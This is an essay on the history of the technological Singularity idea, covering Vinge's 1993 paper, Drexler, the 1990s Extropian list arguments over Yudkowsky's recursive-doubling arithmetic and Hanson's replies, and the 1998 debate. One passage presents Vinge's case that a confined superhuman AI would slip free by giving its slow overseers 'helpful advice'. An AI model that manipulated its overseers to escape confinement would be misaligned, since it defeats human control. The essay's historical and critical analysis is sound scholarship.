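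Vinge expected a runaway because he saw "no reason" why faster progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. His argument has the same gap as Good's, because each generation of minds might find the next one harder to design. Solomonoff had tried to quantify the rate of this process eight years earlier, but his paper isn't among the thirty sources that Vinge listed. Nine of those sources are works of science fiction, including two by Vinge.

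Vinge therefore concluded that the Singularity would "probably" come faster than any earlier technical revolution. The trigger might surprise even the researchers who caused it by adjusting a few parameters in a model that had never done anything before.

When Kelly asked whether he saw evidence that a singularity was coming, Vinge mentioned the absence of any sign of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. He said other civilisations might have become too strange to interact with, and he could see humanity getting strange too. But he also said those civilisations might equally have destroyed themselves, so the absence of signs is weak evidence for a Singularity and no evidence about its speed.

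### Hours, days and months

Vinge did not calculate the very short time scales for which later readers often remember the paper. He wrote that the old rules would disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Later in the paper, he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrived, and answered that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind.

Vinge noted that Greg Bear had depicted the major changes happening in a matter of hours, and cited "Blood Music", a story that *Analog* published in June 1983 and Bear expanded into a novel. The SF Encyclopedia describes the novel's catastrophe as a biological transformation, so the story isn't about computers. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version that *Whole Earth Review* printed in the winter of 1993, leaves out the sentence about Bear but keeps the references to days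 and months.

His analogy gives similar figures by simple division. If superhuman minds made progress a thousand times faster than people do, a century of work would take about five weeks. At a million times, a ratio he used elsewhere in the paper, it would take less than an hour. These are the shortest times one could expect at those speeds, because they assume that only thinking takes time. Vinge wrote more cautiously that developments people had placed "a million years" away would likely come in the next century.

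He also expected people to have years of warning before the Singularity, though he thought its arrival would still surprise them. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving productive jobs to a shrinking elite and eventually causing the long-predicted technological unemployment. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. He recalled that when he began writing, it was easy to think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

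### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a person's but runs much faster. A strongly superhuman mind is better in some way that speed alone can't supply. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of life. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

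Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to life afterwards. Strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem. Even if everything went well and humans became their own successors, he thought, the new era would be too different to judge by the usual ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds.

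The distinction exposes a weak point in his case for speed, because running simulations faster gives only weak superhumanity. For a runaway to reach the strong kind, fast minds of human quality would have to work out how to build better minds, and a dog could not do the equivalent at any speed. People have an advantage over dogs because they already study brains and write programs, but the paper leaves open whether they understand enough to build better minds just by thinking faster.

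### Prevention and confinement

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

The argument is strong for ordinary automation, where each step is profitable and nobody has a clear reason to stop. It is weaker in the extreme case Vinge chose. Governments that all feared the same machine would have reason to agree on a ban, though also to cheat on it, and he did not consider whether they could check each other's compliance.

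Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) described how far technology might go, was more hopeful. By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence would soon be available and would threaten the human status quo. But he thought people could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their output, and use it safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

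Vinge argued against relying on physical barriers to confine the machine. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over some years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge also argued against relying on built-in rules, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would then favour the dangerous version.

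In Vinge's example of the locked house, the fast thinker has a great deal of time to plan, but its masters don't have to act on its advice. Drexler's proposal depends on people examining results before using them, and slow examiners can still refuse whatever they don't understand. They would then have to give up some of the most valuable answers, which a less careful rival might accept. Vinge's case against confinement, like his case against prevention, is therefore strongest when several competitors are racing.

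If neither worked, Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad", and humanity might die out. He found it possibly more frightening that minds of human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing. He took some comfort from a rule he remembered Good proposing in the 1960s, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. However, he could not find the source, and most of his friends didn't believe in the rule. He also thought people could still influence how the transition began, as a small push can start an avalanche, though the right push might not be clear.

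### Intelligence amplification as the easier road

Vinge thought that improving people, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely a much easier way to superhuman intelligence than building a pure AI. He argued that human beings already embody solutions to the hardest problems, so building on them should be easier than working out what people are and then making a machine that is all of that. He cited two precedents from biology, which he described as conjectural: the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis's view that cooperation between organisms drives evolution.

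He also thought that amplification was already under way, though most of its developers hadn't noticed. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and software that would let a group work as a "combination organism". He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. The *Whole Earth Review* version omits this prediction.

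Vinge thought direct links to the brain were further off. A connection carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and one into the optic nerve might carry a million. But the optic nerve connection would need an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes, and adding a new channel to a grown brain would be harder still. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the connection in place.

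Such methods don't fit well with a transition of days or months, because an animal or a child with an improved brain has to grow up before it can help to design the next improvement. Yudkowsky made this objection in his 1998 reply. He argued that a loop in which better technology has to produce better people before they can produce better technology has two stages and takes off slowly. He added that surgical methods would need to begin in infancy to be truly effective. A network that woke up would avoid the delay, but Vinge didn't estimate how quickly it could improve itself. The route he considered easiest therefore gives the least support to a sudden change in most of its forms.

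Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but concluded that he couldn't promise this. One of his reviewers pointed out that improving individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on a human.

### Signs that no Singularity was coming

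Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if he was wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued that thinking machines were impractical. Vinge called their arguments widely respected but paid more attention to how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

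Whether his dates were possible could depend on which of those two figures was right. A thousandfold gap in computer power takes about ten doublings to close, and a ten-billionfold gap takes about thirty-three. If computer power doubled every two years from 1992, the first gap would close around 2012 and the second around 2058, well after 2030.

Vinge thought the larger gap might never close. If it was real, or if Penrose or Searle was right, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work that further progress required. The hardware trend therefore isn't independent evidence for his forecast. He used it to predict intelligent machines, but he thought it would continue only if machines took over more of the design work.

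Without that, people would have very powerful computers that never "woke up". Vinge thought they would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), and had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to prove him wrong.

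## How the Extropians took up the Singularity, 1988 to 1998

Some of the keenest readers of Vinge's argument were Extropians. More had launched *Extropy* in 1988, and *Wired* profiled the group in 1994. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as libertarian techno-optimists who argued online through the 1990s. It lists Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Drexler and Minsky as prominent members, along with Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, all of whom people have suspected of inventing Bitcoin.

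In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when people would be able to live indefinitely and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids. It is uncertain when the word "Singularity" first appeared in the magazine or on the list, but by November 1996 members knew it well enough to disagree about where Vinge had first used it.

### The futures already on offer

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* popularised nanotechnology, meaning molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. This copying could make the change sudden. For example, if each machine copied itself every hour and never ran short of materials, one would become nearly 17 million in a day. Any short copying time would give an abrupt change once the first machine worked. Drexler's own view of the speed is less clear. In the list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues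 (1998), Hanson complained that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast things would then change, but had never defended them in public, as far as Hanson knew.

Moravec's *Mind Children* predicted that robots would eventually take over from people, much as children take over from their parents. Moravec scaled up from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations were best understood, and estimated that the whole brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. On the hardware trend, the first computers of that power would arrive around 2010. Since that trend set the pace, the transition would take decades, which is a soft takeoff.

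Writing about uploads in 1994, Hanson treated them as an economist would treat any workers whom an employer can copy. In his scenario, the supply of labour rises until wages fall to roughly the cost of running the hardware. This doesn't require anyone to be more intelligent than the smartest people alive. When he modelled the economics of machine intelligence in 1998, he found that the world economy could double in a matter of months, compared with about two decades in the 1990s. At one doubling every three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year. Most people would call that sudden, but wages, prices and investment would still exist, and an economist could still analyse them.

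The Australian writer Damien Broderick published *The Spike* in 1997. He took the idea of the Singularity from Vinge and renamed it after the shape of an exponential curve on a chart. Broderick put the event at around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. He told readers not to expect it within the next decade, since the curve would steepen only later. But he couldn't date the event from the curve's shape, because where an exponential looks steep depends on how the chart is drawn.

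Of these, only Drexler's machines could plausibly transform the world in days, and they multiplied goods. Yudkowsky thought enhancing intelligence mattered more. In November 1996, the list discussed a *Fortune* interview whose subject had praised nanotechnology. Several members suggested inviting the interviewee to join, but nobody did, so Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to the interviewee himself. He remarked that the other Extropians seemed unfamiliar with the concept of taking action, and added that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful than a material utopia.

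### A library copy of *True Names*

Yudkowsky was seventeen that autumn. He later described how he had come to the idea in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He had grown up with Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*, and had wanted to wander as an upload through the worlds of his favourite fiction, build his own planet and explore the galaxy without dying. Then he borrowed *True Names* from a library and, on page 47, read Vinge's claim that history would come to a kind of singularity, where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

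This is one reader's memory, but it is some evidence of what the transhumanist books of around 1990 contained. Yudkowsky took uploads, new planets and immortality from Regis, but not the Singularity. He presents Vinge's sentence as a break with all his earlier hopes.

Other members had also met the word through Vinge's stories. In a thread in late November 1996, Finney credited *Marooned in Realtime* with inventing the word, which he took to mean runaway intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the credit might be wrong, because he had first seen the word in Vinge's postscript to the story about the chimpanzee. Neither mentioned the 1983 *Omni* column, which came before the novel. Another member, posting as Twirlip of Greymist, offered an addition to the pages of definitions already online. He suggested that the Singularity was a poetic term, about as rigorous as "sunrise".

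### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky wanted something more rigorous. He had asked on the list how minds that were smarter and faster than people could reach an "intermediate level" and stop. He argued that a smarter being can invent still smarter beings, so everything goes to infinity. Hanson replied that this depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. The task might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step, and nobody knew enough to rule this out.

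On 16 November 1996, Yudkowsky answered with arithmetic. Computer power doubles every two years. When computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. So computer power becomes infinite four years after the machine researchers reach human equivalence. He claimed that this would outrun any task, however steeply its difficulty rose, and that nobody even needed to be smarter. "Recursive Moore's Law" was enough. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, which people often extend to computing power.)

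Two days later, as Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites*, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He said its purpose was to make readers see how incomprehensible anything smarter than a human would be, and he urged them to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. In a passage that Hanson quoted in 1998, Yudkowsky calculated that human-equivalent computers would arrive around 2035 if the old trend held. If the machines matched humanity's total computing power then and kept doubling every two years, people would supply only about 3 per cent of the computing power a decade later. Yudkowsky called this very pessimistic because it ignored the machines' own effect on the trend.

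Suppose the human-equivalent computers take two years to double their own speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years.

At each doubling, the time left is four years divided by the speed reached so far:

| Speed, compared with a human researcher | Time left |
| --- | --- |
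| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 years |
| 4 | 1 year |
| 8 | 6 months |
| 64 | 23 days |
| About a thousand | 34 hours |
| About a million | 2 minutes |

This is the same hyperbolic curve that Solomonoff derived in 1985, though he assumed a growing number of researchers rather than faster ones. Progress does not accelerate in the machines' own time. Each doubling of speed takes them two years of work, so they need forty years to become a million times faster. For people outside, those forty years would last less than four.

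The machines would therefore have to keep Moore's law going for decades of their own time to get far up the table, and forever to reach the end. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s, Bostrom was much less willing to rely on the law, which he thought had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He also pointed out that it must eventually fail, because a given volume and amount of energy can hold only so much information, and a civilisation spreading at or below the speed of light gains volume no faster than the cube of the time elapsed. Any exponential eventually outgrows that limit.

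If his fifteen years are applied to Yudkowsky's machines, so that the trend lasts for fifteen years of their own research and then stops, they would end up about 180 times faster than people, with eight days of the four years left. The limits would prevent infinite speed, but the change would still be fast, and a mind that gets through a year's thinking in two days would be a great shock to everyone else.

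A delay in the physical world affects the sum more. The machines might design a new chip in a week and then have to wait for someone to build the factory. If each generation needed even six months of construction, no doubling could take less than six months, however fast the machines thought, and growth would settle into an ordinary exponential.

### If the next doubling is harder

Hanson replied to the four-year sum the next day. He said that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl, another member, denied that it was doubling even every two calendar years. He thought chips were already close to saturation and memory speed was hardly rising. He was too pessimistic, since computers kept getting much faster for years.

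Hanson's second point was the serious one. Yudkowsky had said that recursive Moore's law would beat any task no matter how its difficulty grew, but improving computers is itself a task. His sum assumes that this one never gets harder. One can drop the assumption by letting each doubling need more work than the last:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Successive doublings take | Infinity after |
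| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 24, 12, 6 months | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 24, 18, 13½ months | 8 years |
| 1.9 times as much | 24, 23, 22 months | 40 years |
| Twice as much | 24, 24, 24 months | Never |
| Three times as much | 24, 36, 54 months | Never |

If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the researchers are twice as fast but have twice as much to do, so the interval stays at two years. The machine's progress would look normal to someone who had watched the computer industry. If each doubling takes three times as much work, progress slows down. Like Solomonoff's infinity point, the prediction depends on the returns to research.

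In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson tested two readings of the essay against history. In the first, the pace of improvement depends on the thinking power of all humanity. But computers did not improve for most of history while humanity multiplied, and the tripling of the population since 1930 had not cut the doubling time to a third. In the second, the pace depends on the effort that goes into computer research. The doubling time should then have shortened over the previous half-century as researchers multiplied, and he did not think it had. He also doubted that a crowd of computer researchers could have achieved much in 1700, or that hiring twice as many people next year would halve the next doubling time.

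He asked whether anyone on the list had figures for the number of researchers, so he was arguing from an impression. A second difficulty, which he didn't discuss, is that doubling the number of researchers isn't the same as doubling how fast they think. Extra people duplicate each other's work, wait for one another's results and have to hold meetings, whereas a team in which everyone speeds up together has no new problems of that kind. A steady doubling time could mean that the work kept getting harder, which would rule out Yudkowsky's infinity, or only that adding people is a poor way to speed it up, which would leave the infinity possible.

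Damien Sullivan, another member, had a better test. The essay described Moore's law as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds", and he pointed out that this was false, because engineers were using chips to lay out and simulate the next generation of chips, which they probably could not have designed otherwise. This feedback loop had already produced steady doublings, and Sullivan could see why the next step might continue them but not why it should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Yudkowsky's best available answer was that people still did most of the thinking, and that removing them would change the result. That may be true, but nobody had seen it happen, and the record of Moore's law can't support the claim.

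### An illustration, after all

Yudkowsky conceded the point about the arithmetic the same day. He wrote that the passage introduced and illustrated positive feedback, and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that nobody could justify continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have just the abilities of human researchers.

This is a fair description of how he used the sum elsewhere. On 30 November 1996, in *Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed a short introduction to the Singularity for outsiders, titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". His outline began with the doubling of computers every two subjective years, which he called the easiest argument to understand. When Twirlip of Greymist objected that it was also the easiest to doubt, Yudkowsky replied in capitals that this was memetic engineering, not philosophy. Twirlip then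 warned that the readers most worth reaching were the ones most likely to think about the claim, and that if they found it silly they would probably distrust the rest. But two weeks earlier Yudkowsky had offered the sum as a reply to a technical objection from Hanson and said it was all anyone needed, so "illustration" doesn't describe that exchange.

He conceded the calculation but kept his conclusion. He had called the projection pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to bring sharp jumps. He also asked whether Hanson would accept that the world might become unrecognisable in a million years. Anyone who accepted that, he argued, had accepted the event and was only insisting that it happen at a comfortable speed. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, progress no longer follows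 the human curve, and that positive feedback tends to drive things to extremes.

That last step needs more support. Compound interest is also a form of positive feedback, and it never makes money grow faster than exponentially. Yudkowsky was right that the human rate of progress would stop being a guide, but he also needed a reason to expect the new rate to keep rising. The arithmetic had been his attempt to provide one.

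### Horizon and Transcend

By then he had a different account, in two stages. The first, which he called the Horizon, begins when someone creates the first transhuman, a mind beyond the human level in at least one respect, and it can last a generation. Progress accelerates, people grow richer, societies come under strain, and war with nanotechnology becomes a worse threat than nuclear annihilation. Near the end, somebody writes a seed AI, a program built to improve its own design. That starts the second stage, the Transcend, in which each version of the program is better at making the next. He thought this stage could take a fraction of a second, and that the seed could start out far less intelligent than a person.

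The first stage, the Horizon, is a soft takeoff, and the second, the Singularity, is an extremely hard one. The Horizon is slow because people have to make each improvement, whereas a program can rewrite itself directly. Yudkowsky expected AI to bring about the Singularity, perhaps with a few specially enhanced programmers writing the last lines of code. If someone wrote the seed program early, humanity could skip the Horizon and its dangers.

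Yudkowsky didn't always draw the line in the same place. In a list post of 14 September 1998, he used "Horizon" for any jump to a faster phase of history. Hunter-gatherers had doubling times of aeons, farmers of millennia, societies with the printing press of centuries, and industrial ones of a few decades. Next would come an Internet that could instantly find whatever someone most wanted to read, with doublings in years or months. The Transcend would be close to instantaneous, and might bring ten thousand years of change in hours.

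He added that there was reason for alarm even without feedback. An ordinary corporation that ran a thousand times faster would produce a year of technological progress every few hours (just under nine). This is the least demanding version of his case because it doesn't depend on rising returns or superhuman insight, but it still requires laboratories, suppliers and factories that also run a thousand times faster.

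Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, tried to say when a program's improvement of itself would take off. He used three quantities. Power is the computing available to the program, efficiency is how well it uses that power, and together they determine its intelligence. More intelligence allows it to find improvements to its own code, which raise efficiency, which raises intelligence again. In symbols that he didn't use, suppose that each unit of added intelligence leads to efficiencies worth another k units. A first gain of one unit then grows to

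1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total is 2 and the process stops. At 0.9, the total is 10. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. He called this the Transcend Point. Below it, the AI has "bottlenecked".

This improved on the four-year sum because it left open whether the returns are large enough and allowed the answer to change as the program grows. He expected the main bottleneck at the stage where an AI has to understand its own architecture. Until then, it could tidy its code but not invent new abilities. His example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which couldn't program new domains for itself. He thought an AI that got past this point would improve in a "sharp snap" and pass the human level without stopping.

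The evidence is thin, as he partly admitted. EURISKO got stuck, which supports the bottleneck but gives no evidence about the snap. He attached "no great force" to his guess that the bottleneck would be the last one. He also allowed that an AI might stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of hardware, if its efficiency and power happened to be just wrong. He put the upper limit at ten years. Although his account begins with a fraction of a second, it also allows for a decade in which people live alongside machines of their own ability.

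### One hour to one year

A program can't rebuild a factory the way it can rewrite its own code, so Yudkowsky turned to nanotechnology for the hardware stage. In his reply to Hanson, he estimated that with as much computing power as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI of transhuman scientific ability running within five years. The Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". With substantially less computing power, building the AI might take ten years. He thought humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996.

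Yudkowsky's upper limit of a year is nearly nine thousand times his lower limit of an hour, so he was admitting a good deal of uncertainty. A government could do something in a year, but nobody could respond to an event that took an hour. He said the range came from an amateur's grasp of fast infrastructure, and that Drexler assured him such infrastructure was possible. If Drexler worried about whether anyone could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him that this was the easier part. Each specialist's prediction of sudden change thus depended on the other being right, and neither could check the other's claim.

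He was candid about why he expected the Singularity at all. It was because he personally thought he could build it.

That made the date depend on effort. Yudkowsky's T-shirts carried the words "Singularity 2005", which he called a target and not a prediction. As a forecaster he guessed, like Vinge, that it would come between 2005 and 2030, though he said he wouldn't be surprised if it came tomorrow. The essay's calculation, starting from 2035, gives about 2039, and the form letter had given 2025. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the date for completing a self-improving AI, with 2005 still preferable. Missing these targets didn't make them false forecasts, but he had also said what he could do in five or ten years with enough resources, based only on his own confidence. He was already saying in 1998 that he had got large parts of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong,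 and he later declared everything he had dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

### Why the idea appealed

The movement's roots in cryonics, which Farman describes, may help explain why the Extropians took up the Singularity. People who had arranged to be frozen needed a future able to revive them, and a runaway in intelligence could bring about one that could do almost anything, perhaps within their lifetimes. Ettinger had already promised his readers a break in history, so the Singularity would probably have seemed less strange to them than to most people. This is an inference from the movement's history, though, and Yudkowsky himself came to the idea through science fiction.

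He thought the idea of the Singularity could spread without the Extropian movement. In the form-letter proposal, he wrote that it would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to remember, and because newcomers needed nothing else to start thinking about the future. He asked contributors to avoid the word "Extropian" unless necessary, since they were packaging the Singularity and not "the cult phenomenon". In the proposed title, "History Ends" would attract attention, 2025 would add urgency, and "If We're Smart Enough" would distinguish it from religious prophecy and tired predictions of doom.

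He had reason to worry about the resemblance. Broderick, who wrote a book in favour of taking the idea seriously, thought it a pity that the dates fell so near those of the superstitious, and wondered whether he himself was waiting for a god in the machine. A forecast with a similar origin in hope or fear can still be true, but that origin gives people a motive to accept weak arguments for it. The four-year calculation stayed in the essay for nearly two years after Hanson had identified what was missing.

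The Singularity also gave Yudkowsky a purpose. The essay offered reaching it as an "Interim Meaning of Life", something worth doing until a greater mind could say what life was really for. He had once been sure that he would survive and be upgraded, but by 1998 he accepted that superhuman minds might take humanity apart for its atoms. He found this bracing and remained loyal to the Singularity, which he now valued because it no longer assured him of a good outcome.

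Some members still believed in the Singularity decades later. John Clark, who had argued in the 1998 discussion that any one of several technologies would be enough to bring it about, was still posting to an Extropian list in November 2025. In *Recursive exponential improvement*, Clark (2025) reported that an AI model had outscored every human candidate on a coding test, and took this as proof that recursive exponential improvement was happening. A test score measures what a model can do, but finding out whether self-improvement is speeding up would require knowing how long each improvement took and how much work went into it, information Hanson had asked for in 1998.

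Yudkowsky described the appeal in a parody of scripture that he posted to the list that September. In it, the Singularity speaks to each believer in the terms of his own profession. Vinge, the mathematician, hears that the models will break down. Drexler hears of complete control over matter, and Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, hears that intelligence will tear down the foundations of the world. Hanson, the economist, hears only foolishness, which will proceed at a rapid but knowable pace.

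## The 1998 debate over Vinge's Singularity

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test a single claim, so in 1998 he organised a debate on Vinge's version of it. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered each of them, and anyone could continue the argument with him on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson (1998) had limited comments to 1,500 words in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, so most of the arguments are sketches.

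Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and Stent were among those invited, but none of them sent a comment. The thirteen people who did came mostly from the Extropian circle, with a few science fiction writers, so their views don't show what experts in general believed. They should have been the group most likely to agree that the Singularity would be sudden, but only Yudkowsky argued that the decisive stage would be almost instantaneous. The best-known reprint, Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, includes eight of the thirteen comments but omits his.

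### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom split the concept into three claims, much as Yudkowsky (2007) later did with his three schools. He called them Verticality (technological progress will become extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone will create minds greater than human ones) and Unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards).

Vinge seemed to hold all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether they were all part of the definition. If the first two came true but people had foreseen much of what followed, it would be unclear whether there had been no Singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past each other.

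Vinge replied by restating his position. He wrote that the creation of superhuman intelligence was a "plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for another few years, and that once such minds existed, further progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

This is much weaker than the 1993 paper. The first point is Superintelligence without the dates of 2005 to 2030, and the second is Unpredictability reduced to a matter of degree. Verticality is no longer part of the concept, although several of Vinge's critics had written mainly to dispute it. Vinge told Bostrom that it was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, though he still expected it.

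### From human-level to superhuman

In Vinge's experience, most people found it hard to believe that anyone would build a machine of human ability, but had less trouble with the step from there to superintelligence. More, by contrast, was sure that human-level AI would come eventually, but doubted that superintelligence would then follow "quickly and almost automatically". He called this rapid succession the first of two assumptions behind the Singularity.

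More granted that people could probably speed up a machine of human ability, producing what Vinge called weak superhumanity. But he argued that a fast mind of human quality would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. He noted that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not used it to produce a higher level. One AI might think much faster than one person, but many people could keep up by dividing the work. More concluded that without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, speed would make no major difference and enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

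The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they can't change part of a colleague's brain overnight and test the result in the morning, or make a thousand copies of the best researcher. Researchers who were programs might be able to do both. Adding people is also a poor substitute for thinking faster. More's better point is that a shortage of ideas might be slowing the work, in which case faster thinking would help only to the extent that it produced ideas.

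Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, raised the same doubt. He argued that if people could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and in forty years had a million times the memory and a million times the speed, they would get "a lot of very fast insects". (A million is about twenty doublings, or one every two years, the usual rate of Moore's law.) To get beyond insects they would need better design methods, which either slow humans would have to invent or machines would have to evolve. Chislenko saw great promise in genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection. But he thought slow test cycles would limit their use in areas like spaceship control, and safety requirements would limit it in nuclear power plants.

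Hanson challenged the idea of runaway growth in intelligence. He wrote that some who believe in it seem to imagine an engineer with the task of making itself 1 per cent smarter. Each success lets the engineer do the task faster next time, and the task never gets harder. If the first improvement takes a month, the infinite series of improvements takes 101 months, so the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in less than eight and a half years. As with Yudkowsky's doubling arithmetic, this result depends on the difficulty staying constant. If each improvement is 1 per cent harder than the one before, each takes a month, and the engineer's intelligence grows at a steady 1 per cent a month without ever becoming infinite.

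Hanson expected the difficulty to rise because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable concepts early, so the economic value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but at a steady rate. Computers had in effect been making engineers smarter for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the engineers' design tasks had been getting harder too.

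The first two examples have little bearing on self-improvement. A student can't use a lesson to get a larger or faster brain, so the falling returns are those of a single design accumulating knowledge. The example of the engineers is much closer, and Sullivan also raised it when the list argued over Moore's law.

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge discussed whether people could understand superhuman minds, but he did not estimate how the difficulty of improving them would grow. But in his reply to More, he described how the effort to create such minds might fail. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had always been obvious that machines would never reach even human level. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that a software system's maximum effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power.

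Under such a rule, going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would only double what the software could do, and doubling it again would take a trillion units. Exponential progress in chips would give the same small gain in software every few years. Vinge said he was not claiming that the rule was true, and admitted that he hadn't defined "effectiveness". But he imagined that if it were true, every attempt to build a large, complex system would end in disaster, and people would remember the Year 2000 bug, the date problem that programmers were then rushing to fix, as just the first famous case.

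He also suggested an early sign of which future was coming. If people kept building systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for very powerful hardware, the Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. The strongest AI systems of the following decades were neural networks, which people train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. This counts in favour of his forecast about software, but it isn't evidence of how quickly a human-level system would become superhuman.

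### From a superhuman mind to a changed world

The second assumption More questioned was that, once a mind greater than human exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks. He found this even more doubtful than the first. To change the world, he argued, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would have to run experiments, wait for the results and mostly work at the pace of slower but more powerful organisations. One superintelligence, or even a few, wouldn't speed up the economy much. Millions of very fast minds working together would bring impressively rapid improvements, but still no break with the past.

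More's main evidence was the history of computers in business. Companies had used computers for decades, but productivity gains had begun to appear only in the few years before the debate, as firms reorganised their work around them. He thought the idea of an overnight transformation "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". He expected superintelligence to become part of the economy and make it grow somewhat faster, which he called "a Surge, not a Singularity".

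Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, made a similar argument using the analogy of an electrical circuit. If a circuit driven at its natural frequency had no resistance, its oscillations would grow without limit, but real circuits always have some resistance. He thought every singularity has a "resistive term" of this kind, in the form of breakdowns, power failures and angry neighbours. Even if a small group of people disappeared into superintelligence, he argued, it would have to deal with everyone else whenever it wanted physical power.

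Vinge disagreed with Benford on this last point. He thought the transcendent minds would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on those who stayed behind. He also told Sandberg, who had written about how technologies spread, that the world was entering an age of throw-away infrastructure. New technology would be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt it even after investing enormous sums in the old kind.

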